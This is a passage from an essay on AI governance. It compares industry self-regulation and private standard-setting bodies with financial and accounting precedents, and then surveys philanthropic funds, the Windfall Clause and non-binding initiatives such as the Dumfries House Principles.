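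A second accounting scandal, at the telephone company WorldCom, helped push the Sarbanes-Oxley Act through Congress in July 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints its five members, no more than two of whom can be certified accountants. The board sets rules for audits, inspects the largest audit firms every year and can bar a firm from auditing listed companies. Listed companies and brokerages must fund the board, so auditors cannot cut off its budget when they dislike an investigation. The act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

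The new board is legally a private non-profit, but its powers come from a statute. Its inspectors have been much harsher than the firms were on one another. In 2023 they found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, although they choose many audits because they are riskier. The board's statutory powers did not protect it from capture. Several of its employees told the accounting firm KPMG which audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG had hired or was trying to hire some of these employees, and it paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

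Accounting standards have a different history, which Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, regards as the better model for AI. Accountants' associations set up an international standards committee in London in 1973. Gadinis calls it a club and says it changed only because the SEC would not otherwise recognise its rules. In 2001 its successor became independent of the industry that had funded it. Board members worked full-time, gave up their positions at accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators from several jurisdictions gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

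### Competition to be lenient

The finance, nuclear and accounting bodies face little or no competition from other overseers. Hadfield, Clark and Ball want several private AI overseers to compete, which should lower their costs and make them quicker to try new methods. Ball expects some to specialise, for instance in open models, and to use AI to write tests and monitor compliance.

But an overseer can also attract clients by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. An agency that gave strict ratings risked losing business, and many top-rated securities fell to junk within a few years. Forest certification has the same weakness. Experiments in other industries have found that auditors report more honestly when the company they audit does not choose or pay them.

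Under Ball's proposal, the government could withdraw a lenient certifier's licence, and the companies it certified would lose their legal protection. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient certifier, and criminals use B's model to cause a disaster that better oversight would have prevented. If the government withdrew the licence, A would lose its protection along with B. A company that expects this has a reason to avoid a lenient certifier from the start. Ball admits that this remedy is "a blunt instrument".

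The remedy might be too weak to change A's choice. If a lenient certifier let A release a model one month earlier, that month was worth $1 billion, and the risk of losing A's protection was 2%, the stricter certifier would be the better choice only if the protection were worth more than $50 billion to A. These numbers are illustrative, but a company under pressure from competitors will usually give more weight to a certain gain this month than to an unlikely loss later.

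Withdrawing a certifier's licence would also be hard because there are so few frontier companies. If three of the five largest used the same certifier, withdrawing its licence would expose three of the country's most valuable companies to lawsuits at once, even if only one had done anything wrong. Officials would be tempted to avoid doing so. Smaller penalties would be more credible, such as fining the certifier or having the government assign each company a different certifier for a year.

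### The limits set by antitrust law

Companies can also use safety standards against their competitors. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and vote against plastic pipe. Plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the vote did not protect the steel companies from an antitrust suit.

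Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has similarly accused the large American AI companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports. The Standards Authority's plans give him some grounds for concern, since three leading companies would create the body that decides what their smaller competitors must prove. Expensive tests also hurt small companies more than large ones.

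Sharing test methods or incident reports is usually easy to defend under antitrust law, because it can improve products without limiting what anyone sells. Ball still thinks companies risk breaking the law if they exchange safety information directly, and suggests sending it through a third party. An agreement among competitors to delay their products would be much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers, rejecting the argument that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A court could reject a similar safety argument from AI companies that agreed to slow down together, even if they were right about the danger.

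Government supervision would help reduce the antitrust risk. Courts have protected some stock-market practices from antitrust suits because the SEC regulates them closely. By going ahead without federal oversight, the three companies have given up both a possible defence and a means of enforcement. They can probably agree on how to test a model, but promising one another not to release a model that failed would be legally risky.

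### The case for and against private rules

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution, is a persistent critic of leaving AI companies in charge. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, he writes, "Power does not regulate itself." He wants democratic institutions to write the rules. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, told ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

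Wheeler would still give the companies some role. At a G7 summit in June 2026, AI executives offered to set standards together with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if government and civil society also took part and the results were enforceable. The history of brokers and auditors supports both conditions. Companies know things that regulators need to know, but they have stopped cooperating when oversight became inconvenient.

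Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, worries more about the government. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided that the president could control every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. The president could therefore dismiss the leaders of a federal AI regulator at will. Gadinis points out that AI companies already do a lot of the necessary work. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and once refused to put facial recognition on police body cameras. But AI companies lack an independent written standard and auditors who can verify that they meet it.

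In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball makes a different argument for private rules. He argues that nobody yet knows how to measure whether an AI system is safe, so the first rules will probably be wrong. Governments change their rules slowly, for good reason, since they can imprison people who break them. A private body can experiment more freely because it can't imprison anyone. Ball admits that this means trusting the AI field with a good deal of power over itself, and he wants the government to oversee the private bodies.

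Ball and Gadinis make a good case for letting a private body write the detailed standards, which will need frequent revision, but they do not show that companies would obey such a body without a law. The international accounting board had little success until governments recognised its standards, and Ball relies on a statute for legal protection. Even Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* says that private bodies can supply technical knowledge but only a government can supply democratic legitimacy.

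Gadinis's warning about presidential control does matter for the precedents, since FINRA and the accounting board both answer to the SEC, which the president now controls. An AI standards body would be harder for any one government to take over if several governments could veto its appointments, as the accounting regulators can. State law could supply some of the enforcement. Gadinis notes that California already makes the largest AI companies publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and has begun registering inspectors. But those inspectors have no common standard to apply.

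### What a workable body would need

In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept FINRA as a starting point but identify five problems that a copy would have to solve. Nguyen used to lead AI work at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi used to advise on AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

- **Independence.** FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber those from the industry. The authors warn that this may not be enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.
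- **National security.** A body that tested every frontier model would learn military secrets and attract spies. It would have to protect its findings without becoming a branch of the intelligence services.
- **Legitimacy.** Other countries have little reason to accept an American body that the industry pays for. The public would also distrust one that ignored worries about jobs, privacy and inequality.
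- **Access and talent.** Companies now decide, one release at a time, what outside testers can see. Most people who know how to test these systems also work for companies.
- **Measurement.** There is no settled way to measure the safety of a frontier model, and a certificate can become outdated when the model changes.

Their first recommendation is to separate three jobs and fund them differently. One organisation would define what counts as "safe" and "tested", without money from AI companies. The companies could pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops AI benchmarks. Evaluation would be separate from both.

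This would reduce the risk that companies buy themselves easy standards, but the standard-setter would have to find donors. Compulsory fees are another possible source of money. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the private board that writes American accounting rules has also received fees from listed companies, which cannot stop paying when they dislike a rule. A similar fee on frontier AI companies would provide steady funding without giving them the same influence, but only a government could impose it.

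## What can philanthropic money do about AI's effects on society?

Philanthropy could pay for a standard-setter that takes no money from AI companies, and for many other things that companies and governments neglect. It works best when a modest sum produces something many people can use, such as a study, a dataset or a new institution. It could not support millions of people who had lost their jobs to AI, even with the fortunes that AI is now creating. Most of this new money is in shares of AI companies, and the people who control it usually help run those companies.

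### Five things money can pay for

Independent research is usually the cheapest work for philanthropies to fund. A few million dollars can pay a team to spend years studying how AI affects hiring, or whether companies' safety tests work. But it matters who pays. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review of 75 papers, found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. AI researchers funded by AI companies probably face similar pressures.

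Donors can also pay for public-interest technology, meaning tools for people who are not profitable customers. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders pledged $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help public defenders, parole officers and social workers.

Helping workers and communities costs more, because each person needs training, advice or income. A foundation can afford to test a retraining scheme in one city and publish the results, but a government would normally have to pay to extend a successful scheme to the whole country.

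Initial funding for a new institution can achieve a lot if someone else later takes over the costs, as governments did with the crop institutes that the Rockefeller Foundation helped to start.

Direct payments are the most expensive option, since the cost grows with every recipient. Sam Altman helped to fund one of the largest American trials. In that trial, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt and colleagues, 2024), researchers gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the second, and its members were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. The larger payments cost about $36 million in total. Paying a million displaced workers $1,000 a month would cost $12 billion a year.

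### The independent foundations

In October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, a coalition that promised $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network lead it, and the other members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million*, an Associated Press story on MarketBeat, lists five priorities: democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. Each member must make grants in at least one of them.

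Early recipients included AI Now, a research institute that studies AI's effects on society, and a Howard University law school project that uses AI to advance civil rights. MacArthur also increased its support for the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism. The members began by coordinating their own grants and planned to add new money in 2026 through a joint fund run by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. This makes it hard to tell how much of the $500 million would have gone to similar causes anyway.

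Humanity AI has promised a lot of money by the standards of the field. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, estimated that private American foundations gave at least $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. The total averages at least $50 million a year, compared with the $100 million a year Humanity AI has promised.

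These foundations can criticise an AI company without its permission, though several have ties to the technology industry. The Packard, Omidyar and Kapor fortunes came from Hewlett-Packard, eBay and the software firm Lotus. Most of Mozilla's income comes from Google, a frontier AI company, which pays to be the default search engine in Mozilla's Firefox browser.

None of Humanity AI's priorities deals directly with the most capable models. The coalition could fund people who help a school district decide whether to buy an AI tutor, or who help actors negotiate over digital copies of their voices. Those are good uses of $100 million a year, but they would have little effect on when OpenAI releases its next model.

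### A proposal for an interim international institution

Harris and Deb proposed a more ambitious use of foundation money, in which one or more donors would immediately create an Interim International AI Institution and later hand it over to the United Nations. In 2024 the UN planned to have a full AI office by the end of 2025, which Harris and Deb thought was too slow when developers could move to whichever country had the weakest rules. Donors can act faster because they can hire experts without first getting 193 governments to agree.

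The institution's first priority would be to help any legislature or regulator writing AI rules. Its lawyers and engineers would try to make different countries' laws compatible, and would draft a licensing system that governments could adopt. They would also write guidelines for testing and build tools to detect misinformation campaigns that use AI.

Other staff would coordinate the many bodies that write technical standards, for example on watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI-made content). The institution would also help universities apply AI to public problems such as climate change. It would keep a record of what worked and what failed so that governments could design a better successor.

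Harris and Deb expected 50 to 60 experts working in one place for three years to cost "tens of millions of dollars". The UN could take ownership of the institution and its assets at the end of the three years, or sooner.

Their model was the United Nations Foundation. In 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in UN dues, the media owner Ted Turner pledged $1 billion of his own money. He created the foundation to channel it to UN causes. The foundation has since brought in hundreds of millions of dollars from other donors, and UN officials oversee how the UN uses the foundation's contributions.

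The budget is realistic for an advisory body. Fifty-five experts at $250,000 a year each would cost about $41 million over three years. But Harris and Deb also wanted the institution to build a global version of the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers access to computers and data. The task force that designed that programme estimated it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Harris and Deb hoped to save money by requiring AI companies to set aside computing capacity for researchers, but only governments could impose that requirement.

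The comparison with Turner is also limited because he gave money to an organisation that governments had already created and authorised, whereas the interim institution would start with staff but no authority. Harris and Deb accept that it would eventually need a democratic mandate. Until then, governments could ignore its advice, so there would be little danger of a donor-funded body imposing its views. A poorer country without its own experts might find the advice harder to refuse, though.

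No donor seems to have taken up the idea. The UN opened an office for digital and emerging technologies in January 2025, and that August the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments. These bodies cover research and discussion, but they don't give small countries a team of lawyers and engineers to call on when drafting a law. Donors could still fund that part of the plan fairly cheaply.

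### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than all the members of Humanity AI combined, because it owns about a quarter of the company it controls. It has promised an initial $25 billion for health and for technical ways of making society more resilient to AI. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), OpenAI declined to say when it would spend this money.

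EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the foundation's interests in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. This included about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, which the foundation will receive if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held.

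That comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation received its stake only in late October 2025 and has given more since. In April 2026 it started a programme on Alzheimer's disease. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. One recipient, OpenADMET, will publish data on how the body absorbs small molecules, which could help researchers spot drugs that are likely to fail. Philanthropy is well suited to funding these datasets, because they could help many laboratories but no single laboratory has enough reason to pay for them.

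The OpenAI Foundation also gives to local organisations. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 non-profits that will share $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each. They can spend the money as they like and do not have to use OpenAI's products.

These two rounds totaled at least $175 million, already more than Humanity AI plans to spend in a year. But at $175 million a year, the foundation would need more than 140 years to spend $25 billion. To spend much faster, it will have to sell shares or borrow against them. Selling shares should not end its control of OpenAI, which comes from separate rights.

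OpenAI also makes grants, which makes it harder to distinguish the charity from the company. In August 2026, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* announced support for 14 outside projects on economic opportunity and resilience. A group that studies AI policy may therefore receive money from a company with a direct interest in the group's conclusions.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

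On 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced its own fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) promised the fund 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. It suggested the fund might make large donations to charities or pay "specific populations" directly. One possible use is to help workers harmed by AI. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing such harm but thought "bolder approaches may be needed".

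The fund is a limited liability company (LLC), and Anthropic owns all of it. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could give in different ways. It promised that none of the fund's shares would pay for lobbying or political campaigns.

*Five Percent, If* (Token Runner, 2026) compares the announcement with Anthropic's prospectus, which Anthropic filed eight days later and which added details. By then Anthropic had already given the fund 846,840,960 non-voting shares, worth about $70 billion at the public offering price of $83 a share. The prospectus does not mention a stockholder vote.

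Anthropic's board may also add up to 2% more of the company's shares to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone. The first milestone is 50% above the offering price, or $124.50, the second is $186.75 and the third is about $280. The price must close above a milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, so the first addition cannot happen before spring 2027. Three additions could bring the fund's total to roughly 11%, but the board does not have to make any of them.

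Putting shares into the fund has not yet moved any wealth out of Anthropic. Because the fund is a subsidiary, Anthropic's accounts do not count the shares as outstanding while the fund holds them. Other shareholders will bear a cost only when the fund gives away or sells shares, which dilutes their ownership.

Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, says in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that the fund does not have to give anything away and that Anthropic could take all the money back. Anthropic's board decides where the money goes until it approves a governance structure for the fund. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the structure in the coming months.

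A for-profit company owns the fund, and that company's directors control it, so for now it is not a non-market body. The best counterargument is that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of those directors. The directors it chooses may well be more generous than ordinary ones, but they also have duties to shareholders, who would gain if the shares stayed where they are.

Anthropic could settle the question by giving the shares permanently to a foundation with its own board. This would be somewhat less flexible, but the foundation could then fund work Anthropic disliked, such as research into the company's failures.

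The fund is only part of the giving connected with Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, notes that about half of the employees take part in a programme that matches their share donations, at a rate of three to one for early staff. Together with the founders' pledges and the new fund, these donations bring the shares promised to the public good to roughly 20% of the company. Much of that may go to independent charities, so Anthropic's employees could finance more non-market work than the fund does.

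### What the law requires funders to pay out

American tax law treats the three kinds of funder differently. A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one family or company, must pay out about 5% of the value of its investments each year. Grants and reasonable administrative costs count toward this amount. A foundation that falls short owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and then 100% if it still does not pay out the money. A private foundation also usually cannot own more than 20% of a company's voting shares, counting its insiders' shares. This limit is one reason American foundations rarely control large companies as Danish ones do.

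Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, a category Congress designed for organisations with broad public support. The law sets no minimum payout for public charities or for LLCs, which are not charities.

| | Private foundation | OpenAI Foundation (public charity) | Anthropic's fund (LLC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum yearly payout | About 5% of investments | None | None |
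| Can the founder take the money back? | No | No | Yes |
| Lobbying | Almost entirely forbidden | Allowed within limits | No limit from charity law, but Anthropic has promised none |
| Who can enforce its purpose | Tax authorities and state attorneys general | Tax authorities and state attorneys general | Nobody outside the company, unless Anthropic creates a binding duty |

Under the 5% rule, the OpenAI Foundation would have had to pay out more than $8 billion a year from its $167 billion, about 200 times what it gave in 2025. A newly rich foundation could waste a lot of money if it spent that much before it had enough staff to choose projects well. This is a good reason to start slowly, but it becomes less convincing every year.

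### What 5% of a $2 trillion company would buy

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offering price. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading. At $2 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $100 billion. A fund that held this stake and followed the 5% payout rule for private foundations would pay out $5 billion a year.

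That is 50 times what Humanity AI plans to spend each year, and more than half the yearly budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research. It could transform whole fields if it were spent on research or new institutions.

The $5 billion would do much less as income support. The federal government spends about $100 billion a year on food assistance for people with low incomes, so $5 billion would cover about 18 days of it, or little more than one day of Social Security, the national pension and disability system. If the fund gave away its whole $100 billion at once, each American would receive about $290.

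The stake's value also depends on a single company. If Anthropic's value fell to $500 billion, the stake would be worth $25 billion and a 5% payout would be $1.25 billion. Turner, who pledged his UN gift in Time Warner stock, lost most of his fortune after the company's merger with AOL, though he eventually paid in full. An ordinary charity would reduce this risk by selling most of its shares and buying other investments.

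A fund that holds Anthropic shares has one good reason to keep some of them. If AI displaces many workers, AI companies will probably be very profitable, so the fund would be richest when people most needed its help. This works only if the fund's shares are in a company that does well. If a rival took most of the market, workers could lose their jobs while the fund's shares lost their value.

### The Windfall Clause

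*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies agree in advance to donate a large part of any extraordinary profits. Companies would sign before anyone knew which of them, if any, would earn such profits. If every leading company signed, the plan would not depend on guessing the winner. Signing early would be cheap for each company because it would probably never have to pay, and it would bring goodwill from employees, governments and the public.

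The proposal measures profits against the output of the whole world economy and applies rates in brackets, like an income tax. One illustrative schedule runs as follows:

| Part of profits, as a share of world output | Share of that part donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $120 trillion, roughly what it is now, and a company makes $3 trillion in profit in one year. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion. It owes 1% of the next $1.08 trillion, which is $10.8 billion, and 20% of the remaining $1.8 trillion, which is $360 billion. The total is $370.8 billion, or about 12% of its profit.

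By contrast, a company that earned $150 billion would owe only $300 million. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would owe anything yet. The clause therefore doesn't help with the early effects of AI, whereas Anthropic's fund could start paying immediately if the board chose.

The main objections concern enforcement. A company that earned 2.5% of the world's output would be richer than most governments. It could hire the best lawyers, move profits to a subsidiary that had not signed, or threaten to leave the country. Its shareholders might also sue the directors for giving away so much. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American courts generally let directors make donations that could benefit the company. Their argument is convincing for a contract signed early, when the expected cost is low, but no court has considered a gift of hundreds of billions of dollars.

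A clause would be easier to enforce if an independent charity had the right to sue for the money, or if the company issued shares or options to that charity at the start. A charity that held shares or options would not have to rely on the company's willingness to pay later. The OpenAI Foundation's rights to extra shares work somewhat like this.

Another difficulty is persuading companies to sign. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examined this with a mathematical model of companies racing to build transformative AI. If the winner must share its prize, each company has less reason to cut corners on safety to win. In the model, companies often gained by signing, especially when the race was more dangerous, and they rarely wanted to withdraw after learning how strong their rivals were. But real companies may be less rational than those in the model,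 and each may be more confident that it will win.

No frontier AI company is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI's original cap on its investors' returns had a similar purpose, since profits above the cap would have gone to OpenAI's non-profit, but the 2025 restructuring removed it. The Windfall Trust, also a non-profit, more broadly studies ways to share AI's gains widely, including through taxes and public funds.

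### Rival plans for sharing AI wealth

Meanwhile, Anthropic, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have suggested simpler plans, which VandeHei and Allen compare by who would control the wealth. Anthropic would keep control through its fund. Musk responded by urging Anthropic to give shares "directly to the public", and promised to give every American child a share of his company SpaceX in 2027. Altman has suggested giving the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI through a national investment fund that could pay dividends to citizens.

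| Plan | Size | Who would decide how to use the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of shares; $100 billion at a $2 trillion value | Anthropic's board, for now | Shares already in the fund |
| Musk's giveaway | One share per child, worth about $150; roughly $10.5 billion in all | Each child's family | Promised, with no details |
| Altman's public stake | 5% of OpenAI; about $43 billion at its March 2026 value | The US government | An early idea that would probably need an act of Congress |

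Musk's plan gives a company the least control, because families could keep the shares or sell them. But $150 would make very little difference to any child. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, told Marketplace that Musk could save about $7 billion in taxes by making the gift through a charity. If so, other taxpayers would bear much of the cost. A similar gift is already under way through Trump Accounts, the government's tax-favoured investment accounts. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and her husband pledged shares worth about $320 million to 2 million children in July.

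Altman's plan resembles the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Alaska's fund is worth more than $80 billion and paid $1,000 to each eligible resident in 2025, but the state has only about 740,000 people. The government could give each American about $125 by paying out OpenAI's $43 billion all at once, or about $6 a year by paying out 5% annually. Other companies would have to join before the dividends mattered much.

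A public stake would give voters some say through Congress, which neither of the other plans would do. It would also make the government a part-owner of a company it has to regulate. Officials who delayed a dangerous model would reduce the value of the public's shares, and rivals might suspect them of favouring OpenAI. A tax on all AI companies' profits would raise money without giving the government a stake in one of them.

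All three plans mainly or entirely benefit Americans, though Anthropic's fund can also give elsewhere. Workers in India or the Philippines who answer phones or write code for foreign clients could lose their jobs to the same AI systems, and they have no claim on an American public fund. Private philanthropy has an advantage here because a donor can help people in another country without needing their votes.

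### Why other non-profits worry about AI money

Many non-profits have responded warily to these offers. More than 60 organisations belong to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that formed when OpenAI was considering ending the non-profit's control. Orson Aguilar, one of its leaders, asked in the Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the OpenAI Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

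Part of the worry is about the OpenAI Foundation's independence from the company. When Californian non-profit health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, the state made sure their charitable wealth went to separate foundations. One began with a large block of an insurer's stock and sold it over several years. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation contrasts this separation with the OpenAI Foundation, whose board is still nearly the same as the company's. The coalition also wants the foundation to diversify its investments, so that a fall in AI shares does not wipe out its charitable money.

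Other critics fear that grants will buy silence. When OpenAI set up a $2 million programme for research on AI's harms, some called it "grantwashing", meaning that small grants would make the company look responsible while giving researchers a reason not to criticise it. During its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI also subpoenaed several non-profits, demanding their internal messages and looking for links to him. Companies in lawsuits often seek documents from outsiders, but a small charity may hesitate to criticise an organisation that can fund it or subpoena it.

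So far there is little evidence that the grants themselves have silenced anyone. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, accepted $450,000 from OpenAI's community fund and stayed in the coalition. Its director said the grant imposed no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to any charity. Self-censorship is hard to detect, though, and a single grant is easier to give up than funding that pays half a group's staff.

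The danger will grow if AI companies' money comes to dominate the field. An institute that gets 10% of its budget from the OpenAI Foundation can afford to lose it, but one that gets 70% would have to dismiss most of its staff if the money stopped, and other funders might be unable to fill the gap. Humanity AI's $100 million a year can keep a few dozen critical organisations going, but it could not replace billions. Long grants without conditions would help, as would a rule that no AI-linked donor may supply more than a small part of an organisation's budget.

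Money from the AI industry can also cause political problems for the groups that accept it. Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they will do the most good. Olson reports that the Trump White House has attacked the movement, and that a former White House official mocked Anthropic's approach to charity by citing a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei compared the badness of an infant's death with an adult's. If a group uses Anthropic's money to study job losses, some officials may dismiss its results because Anthropic paid for them.

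## What can a body do without ownership, money or legal power?

A body without shares, money or legal authority can still bring rivals together, review a company's decisions or find out what the public wants. Each method should be judged by whether it has led a company to change a decision to its own disadvantage. This has happened a few times, usually because the company had promised beforehand to comply or because respected advisers were ready to resign publicly. There is no public record of a frontier AI company delaying or withdrawing a model for either reason.

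### The Dumfries House Principles

Work on ten principles for AI began in September 2026, when King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) lists Jensen Huang, Demis Hassabis, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, among the guests. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks. The King held a reception at Buckingham Palace on 4 December to mark its publication. He is a head of state, but neither he nor Ditchley can regulate anyone.

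Three of the principles concern AI's potential to drive progress, create more fulfilling work and widen access to education. Under others, AI must serve people and the environment, and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. The rest are about safety and power. Developers should be prudent at the frontier and make AI safe, honest and transparent by design. Nobody should have power over AI without being accountable for it, and humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles apply to both the physical and digital worlds.

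Each principle comes with "practical implications", and Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) describes some of them. People should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education and security. Children and vulnerable adults need special protection from manipulation. Data centres may not be sustainable if companies build them without consulting local people.

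It is unclear whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories". But Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) mentions only "participants" from those companies and Amazon who contributed to the work, and Faisal reports that there is no list of signatories. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that the company welcomed the principles, but neither welcoming them nor helping to write them is a promise to follow them.

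Nobody will check whether companies follow the principles, and there are no deadlines or penalties. Most of the principles are also too general to break. A company with a model that is very good at finding security flaws could call it prudent either to hold the model back for six months or to release it with some safeguards. The right to appeal to a human is much more specific, since a hospital, for example, would need someone who can reverse the AI's decision. But this duty would fall mainly on the organisations that use AI, not those that build it. European data-protection law has also required something similar since 2018 for important decisions that a computer makes alone.

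Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, gave the principles a qualified welcome. He said that companies cannot go on as if they alone "get to decide what happens", according to The New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026). Hassabis sees the lack of rules as a strength, and praised the initiative for looking beyond regulation to the values people want to live by, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

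The meetings may prove more useful than the text. Ditchley's director, James Arroyo, said that only the King could have brought these people together. In ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI gave two reasons: the cachet of Buckingham Palace, and Britain's position outside the contest between the United States and China. Companies need somewhere to find out whether each would slow down if the others did, and a host with nothing to sell can provide it. The King asked for "more rapid and practical implementation". The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a global agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. If the principles shape that agreement, they will have had a real effect, though the agreement's force would come from governments.

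### The Partnership on AI

The principles are too new to have a track record, but the Partnership on AI has been bringing companies and their critics together for ten years. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it as a non-profit in 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. Universities and campaign groups also joined, and people from outside the companies held half the seats on the original board.

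The Partnership on AI has produced some useful work. In 2019 it warned American courts against using software to predict which defendants would reoffend. The next year it launched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses that another non-profit now runs. In 2023 it published guidance on AI-generated media, which OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC agreed to support. Supporters also had to write case studies of how they applied it, so outsiders had something to examine.

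The digital-rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after more than a year as a member. It said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now favoured a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, which the corporate members were never likely to adopt together. Its resignation does not prove that the Partnership had no effect, but nobody has identified an important product that a company gave up because of the Partnership.

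The Partnership needs its member companies to stay because their membership makes its guidance worth reading, and they could leave if it demanded something expensive. An organisation in this position will tend to work on questions where its members already mostly agree. This is a sensible way to improve the labelling of AI images, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

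### The Holy See

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is a borderline case of a non-state body because it has diplomats and its own small territory. But it does not regulate AI companies. Its influence comes from the Church's roughly 1.4 billion members and from governments that listen to it. Its head, Pope Leo XIV, does not depend on AI companies for members or money.

On 25 May 2026, the Pope published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about AI. It called for robust regulation and for developers to work for the common good instead of profit. The Pope presented it in person, which popes rarely do, and Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah was in the audience, according to Wikipedia's *Magnifica Humanitas* article.

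On 30 October the Pope told AI researchers at the Vatican that the ethical principles were already known. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that he called international institutions to put them into practice the "most urgent" need. He wanted shared standards and independent oversight, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. This diagnosis is better than another list of principles, but the Pope did not say who should create the institutions.

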